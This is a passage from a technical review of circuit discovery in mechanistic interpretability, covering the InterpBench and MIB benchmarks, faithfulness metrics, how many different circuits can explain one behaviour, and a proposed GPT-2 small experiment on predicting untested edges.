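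Gupta and colleagues therefore used compiled transformers as blueprints for training more realistic ones. They assigned each head and MLP in the blueprint to a component in the same layer of a new transformer. During training, they patched matching components in both networks with values from another input and penalised the new network if its output differed from the blueprint's. An earlier version of this method included only these steps, so unassigned components could help compute the output. Gupta and colleagues also patched the unassigned components and penalised any change in the output. The result, InterpBench, has 86 semi-synthetic transformers, of which 85 implement compiled programs and one implements a simplified IOI circuit.

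In the example that Gupta and colleagues show, the weights of a semi-synthetic network have a similar distribution to those of a normally trained transformer. They also ran ACDC on compiled, semi-synthetic and normally trained networks and removed the components that it rejected. The semi-synthetic networks' accuracy followed that of the normally trained networks more closely than the compiled networks' accuracy did. But all of these transformers are tiny, so the results don't show that semi-synthetic networks resemble large language models. Each network performs a single task, and even the IOI model has only six layers with four heads each and a residual stream of 64 numbers, compared with 768 in GPT-2 small.

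The "known" wiring also depends on the intervention. Components outside the circuit had no effect when Gupta and colleagues replaced their activations with averages, but some had an effect when the replacements were zeros. The training constrains how whole components affect the output, not how each connection does, so an extra connection that never affects the output could go undetected. The networks have very small gradients, perhaps because Gupta and colleagues trained them to perfect accuracy. The small gradients may explain why EAP did badly on these networks, and they could make a learner's advantage over gradient scores look larger than it would be in an ordinary network.

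The main obstacle to testing graph completion is that the circuits are too small. In the CircuitLasso comparison, the circuits for the synthetic tasks had about three edges each, so revealing half the edges would give the learner one or two positive examples.

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), covers four language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B, on IOI, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question. It also includes a semi-synthetic IOI model with known edges. On that model, the best gradient method had an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.44 for random scores and 0.28 for patching every edge exactly. On GPT-2 small, however, exact patching preserved IOI behaviour best.

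Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching performed poorly because it was slow and they ran it on fewer examples. It also tests each edge separately, which may not predict what happens when many edges change together. Random scores should average 0.5, so the 0.44 suggests that results from this one small model are noisy. Still, a learner trained on those exact patches could predict the results of held-out patches perfectly but infer the wrong edges.

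### Keeping only the circuit

Nobody has a list of correct edges for real language models, so researchers usually keep the predicted circuit intact, patch everything else with values from a corrupted prompt, and measure how much of the behaviour remains, which Mueller and colleagues call faithfulness. As with a single patch, the score is the share of a gap in logit difference that the circuit closes. Here the gap is between the network with every component patched and the intact network.

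"MIB: A Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark" measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, and plots the results as a curve, so that a method isn't judged by a single circuit. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line at 1, and zero is best.

An incorrect graph can have a high CPR. Faithfulness exceeds 1 when a circuit leaves out components that work against the right answer, such as the negative name movers. One gradient method reached a CPR of 3.20 on IOI in Gemma-2-2B, whereas a method whose circuits matched the full network at every size would score about 1. CMD penalises such omissions, but small circuits have little effect on it. Circuits with 50% to 100% of the edges make up half of the range of sizes it covers, and circuits with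 less than 1% of the edges make up only 1%. A method that needs 5% of the edges to reproduce the behaviour has a CMD only about 0.03 worse than one that needs 1%.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest on this benchmark. One team noticed that some edges had positive gradient scores on one sample of a task's prompts and negative scores on another, so it resampled the data repeatedly and removed the edges with unstable signs. This filter and two other changes to edge selection gave especially good CMD scores. Another team scored whole paths through the network. On IOI, this gave a CMD of 0.02 in GPT-2 small but 0.57 in Qwen-2.5 0.5B, where random circuits scored 0.72. A good result on one model is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on another.

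The test can also be too lenient about edges. Many researchers keep every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared this with keeping only the selected edges, using the edges that ACDC had found in all of their prompt conditions. Keeping every outgoing connection raised accuracy by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest. This method is of little use for checking a completed graph, because it restores many of the connections that the learner excluded.

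Even circuits that researchers traced by hand and use as references may contain unnecessary edges. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues compared the effect of removing an edge from a circuit with the effect of removing one from a random path added to it. If the circuit's own edge matters no more than the random one, it is probably redundant. They applied this and other tests to two synthetic circuits and four from trained transformers. The synthetic circuits behaved as expected, but the transformer circuits only partly met the criteria. In two circuits, removing 20% of the edges made little difference.

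### Many graphs for one behaviour

Preserving behaviour isn't enough to identify the graph, because more than one circuit can do it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons, which made it small enough for them to run every possible circuit as a separate network. They found that 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly, and that each had an average of 536 possible interpretations in terms of logic gates.

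The median number of explanations across repeated training runs rose from 38 for networks with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 for those with five. No network had exactly one explanation. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone. They acknowledge that these networks differ drastically from language models.

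Stricter tests do not necessarily determine the edges. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* describes a toy network in which many circuits preserved the behaviour when everything else was corrupted, and many destroyed it when they were corrupted. The blog post then describes two tests of the rest of the network. A circuit is complete if the rest cannot restore the behaviour in a corrupted run, and independent if corrupting the rest does no harm. These two tests singled out one set of nodes, but the best circuits with those nodes had different edges and the same scores.

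Bayat Makou and colleagues found a similar pattern in trained language models. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, using three sets of prompts for each of four word-frequency bands and three for a mixed sample. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of edges in both divided by the number in at least one. Even within one frequency band, the average overlap ranged from 0.795 in the smallest model to 0.385 in the largest. But a circuit was about as accurate on another set's prompts as on its own, with the ratio of the two accuracies between 0.990 and 1.017.

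Different frequency bands produced slightly different circuits, but the differences had little to do with frequency. Edges found in only one band improved accuracy on the other bands almost as much as on that band. In all but the smallest model, the edges that appeared in most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To check that their methods could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. The circuits for the two rules differed in their edges and their behaviour. The study did not examine separate token positions or features, so specialisation could still exist there.

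These overlaps limit what a learner could achieve with labels from ACDC. If two circuits are the same size and have an overlap of 0.385, about 56% of the edges in one also appear in the other. A second ACDC run would therefore predict the first circuit with a precision of only 56%, even though it tests the edges directly, so a learner that scored 56% would do as well as a complete rerun. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the extraction and keeping the edges that appear in most runs, which raised accuracy by about five percentage points.

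The completion problem can have a single answer even when several different sets of connections are each enough to preserve a behaviour. Once the researcher has fixed the prompts, replacement values and threshold, path patching in the intact network gives each connection one label. Testing whether a predicted graph preserves the behaviour can show that the graph is useful, but patching results withheld from the completion method are a better test of its individual edges.

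### A proposed experiment

This proposal would test whether a learner trained on a few activation-patching experiments predicts untested edges better than simpler methods that use the same amount of compute. It uses GPT-2 small because the model is small enough for a researcher to test every edge directly and check the predictions.

The researcher would first path patch all 32,000 connections on 1,000 prompt pairs and record the change in logit difference. At a thousand runs a second, this would take about nine hours for each behaviour. Using separate prompts, the researcher would set the threshold so that about 1% of connections, or 320, count as edges. Labelling every connection again on new prompts would show how consistent the labels are, which limits how accurately any method can predict them.

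The learner would see the results for only 1,000 connections, which would take one million runs. Half of these connections would be chosen at random and half for their high gradient scores, and the results would be reweighted to correct for this selection. The learner would also receive the gradient scores, weights and recorded activations for every connection.

**Hidden senders.** The researcher would divide the 156 heads and MLPs into four groups. In each of four rounds, they would hide every outgoing connection of one group and use the whole budget on the other three. By the end, the learner would have predicted each component's outgoing connections without data from any patch to that component.

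**Confounded non-edges** are hidden connections between components that vary together as strongly as those joined by real edges, although patching the connection changes neither the receiver nor the output. The researcher would report the false-alarm rate for these connections separately, because most non-edges are easy to recognise and a low overall rate could conceal failure on the confounded ones.

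The learner would face two rivals on the hidden senders, neither of which uses any patches:

- **Gradient scores alone.** The researcher would rank connections by EAP-ig, after removing those whose sign changes between samples.
- **Activation regression alone.** CircuitLasso would rank them by the size of its coefficients. It gives one score per pair of components, so all three connections between two heads would share a score. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* notes that the method aims to recover structure rather than behaviour, so real edges are a fairer measure than faithfulness.

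A further control would train the same learner on shuffled labels. If it did just as well, the patches would have taught it nothing.

The last comparison would use the same million runs for direct patches. One version would patch the 1,000 connections with the highest gradient scores and treat the others as non-edges. Another would test every connection on about 31 prompt pairs, or stop early on those with no visible effect and use the leftover runs on the rest. These methods could patch any sender, so in this comparison the learner should be allowed to as well.

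The main score would be the number of real edges among each method's top 320 connections, averaged over several behaviours. If the learner beat gradient scores on random pairs but not on hidden senders, it would probably have learned only which senders are hubs. If it succeeded on hidden senders but produced as many false positives on confounded pairs as the regression did, it would not have learned to recognise confounding from the labels.

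If the completed graph passed both tests but did worse than direct patches, inference would work but would not be worth using on GPT-2 small. It might still be worth using for SAE features, because a million runs would test fewer than one in a thousand of the 1.07 billion connections between two dictionaries, even with only one prompt pair per connection.
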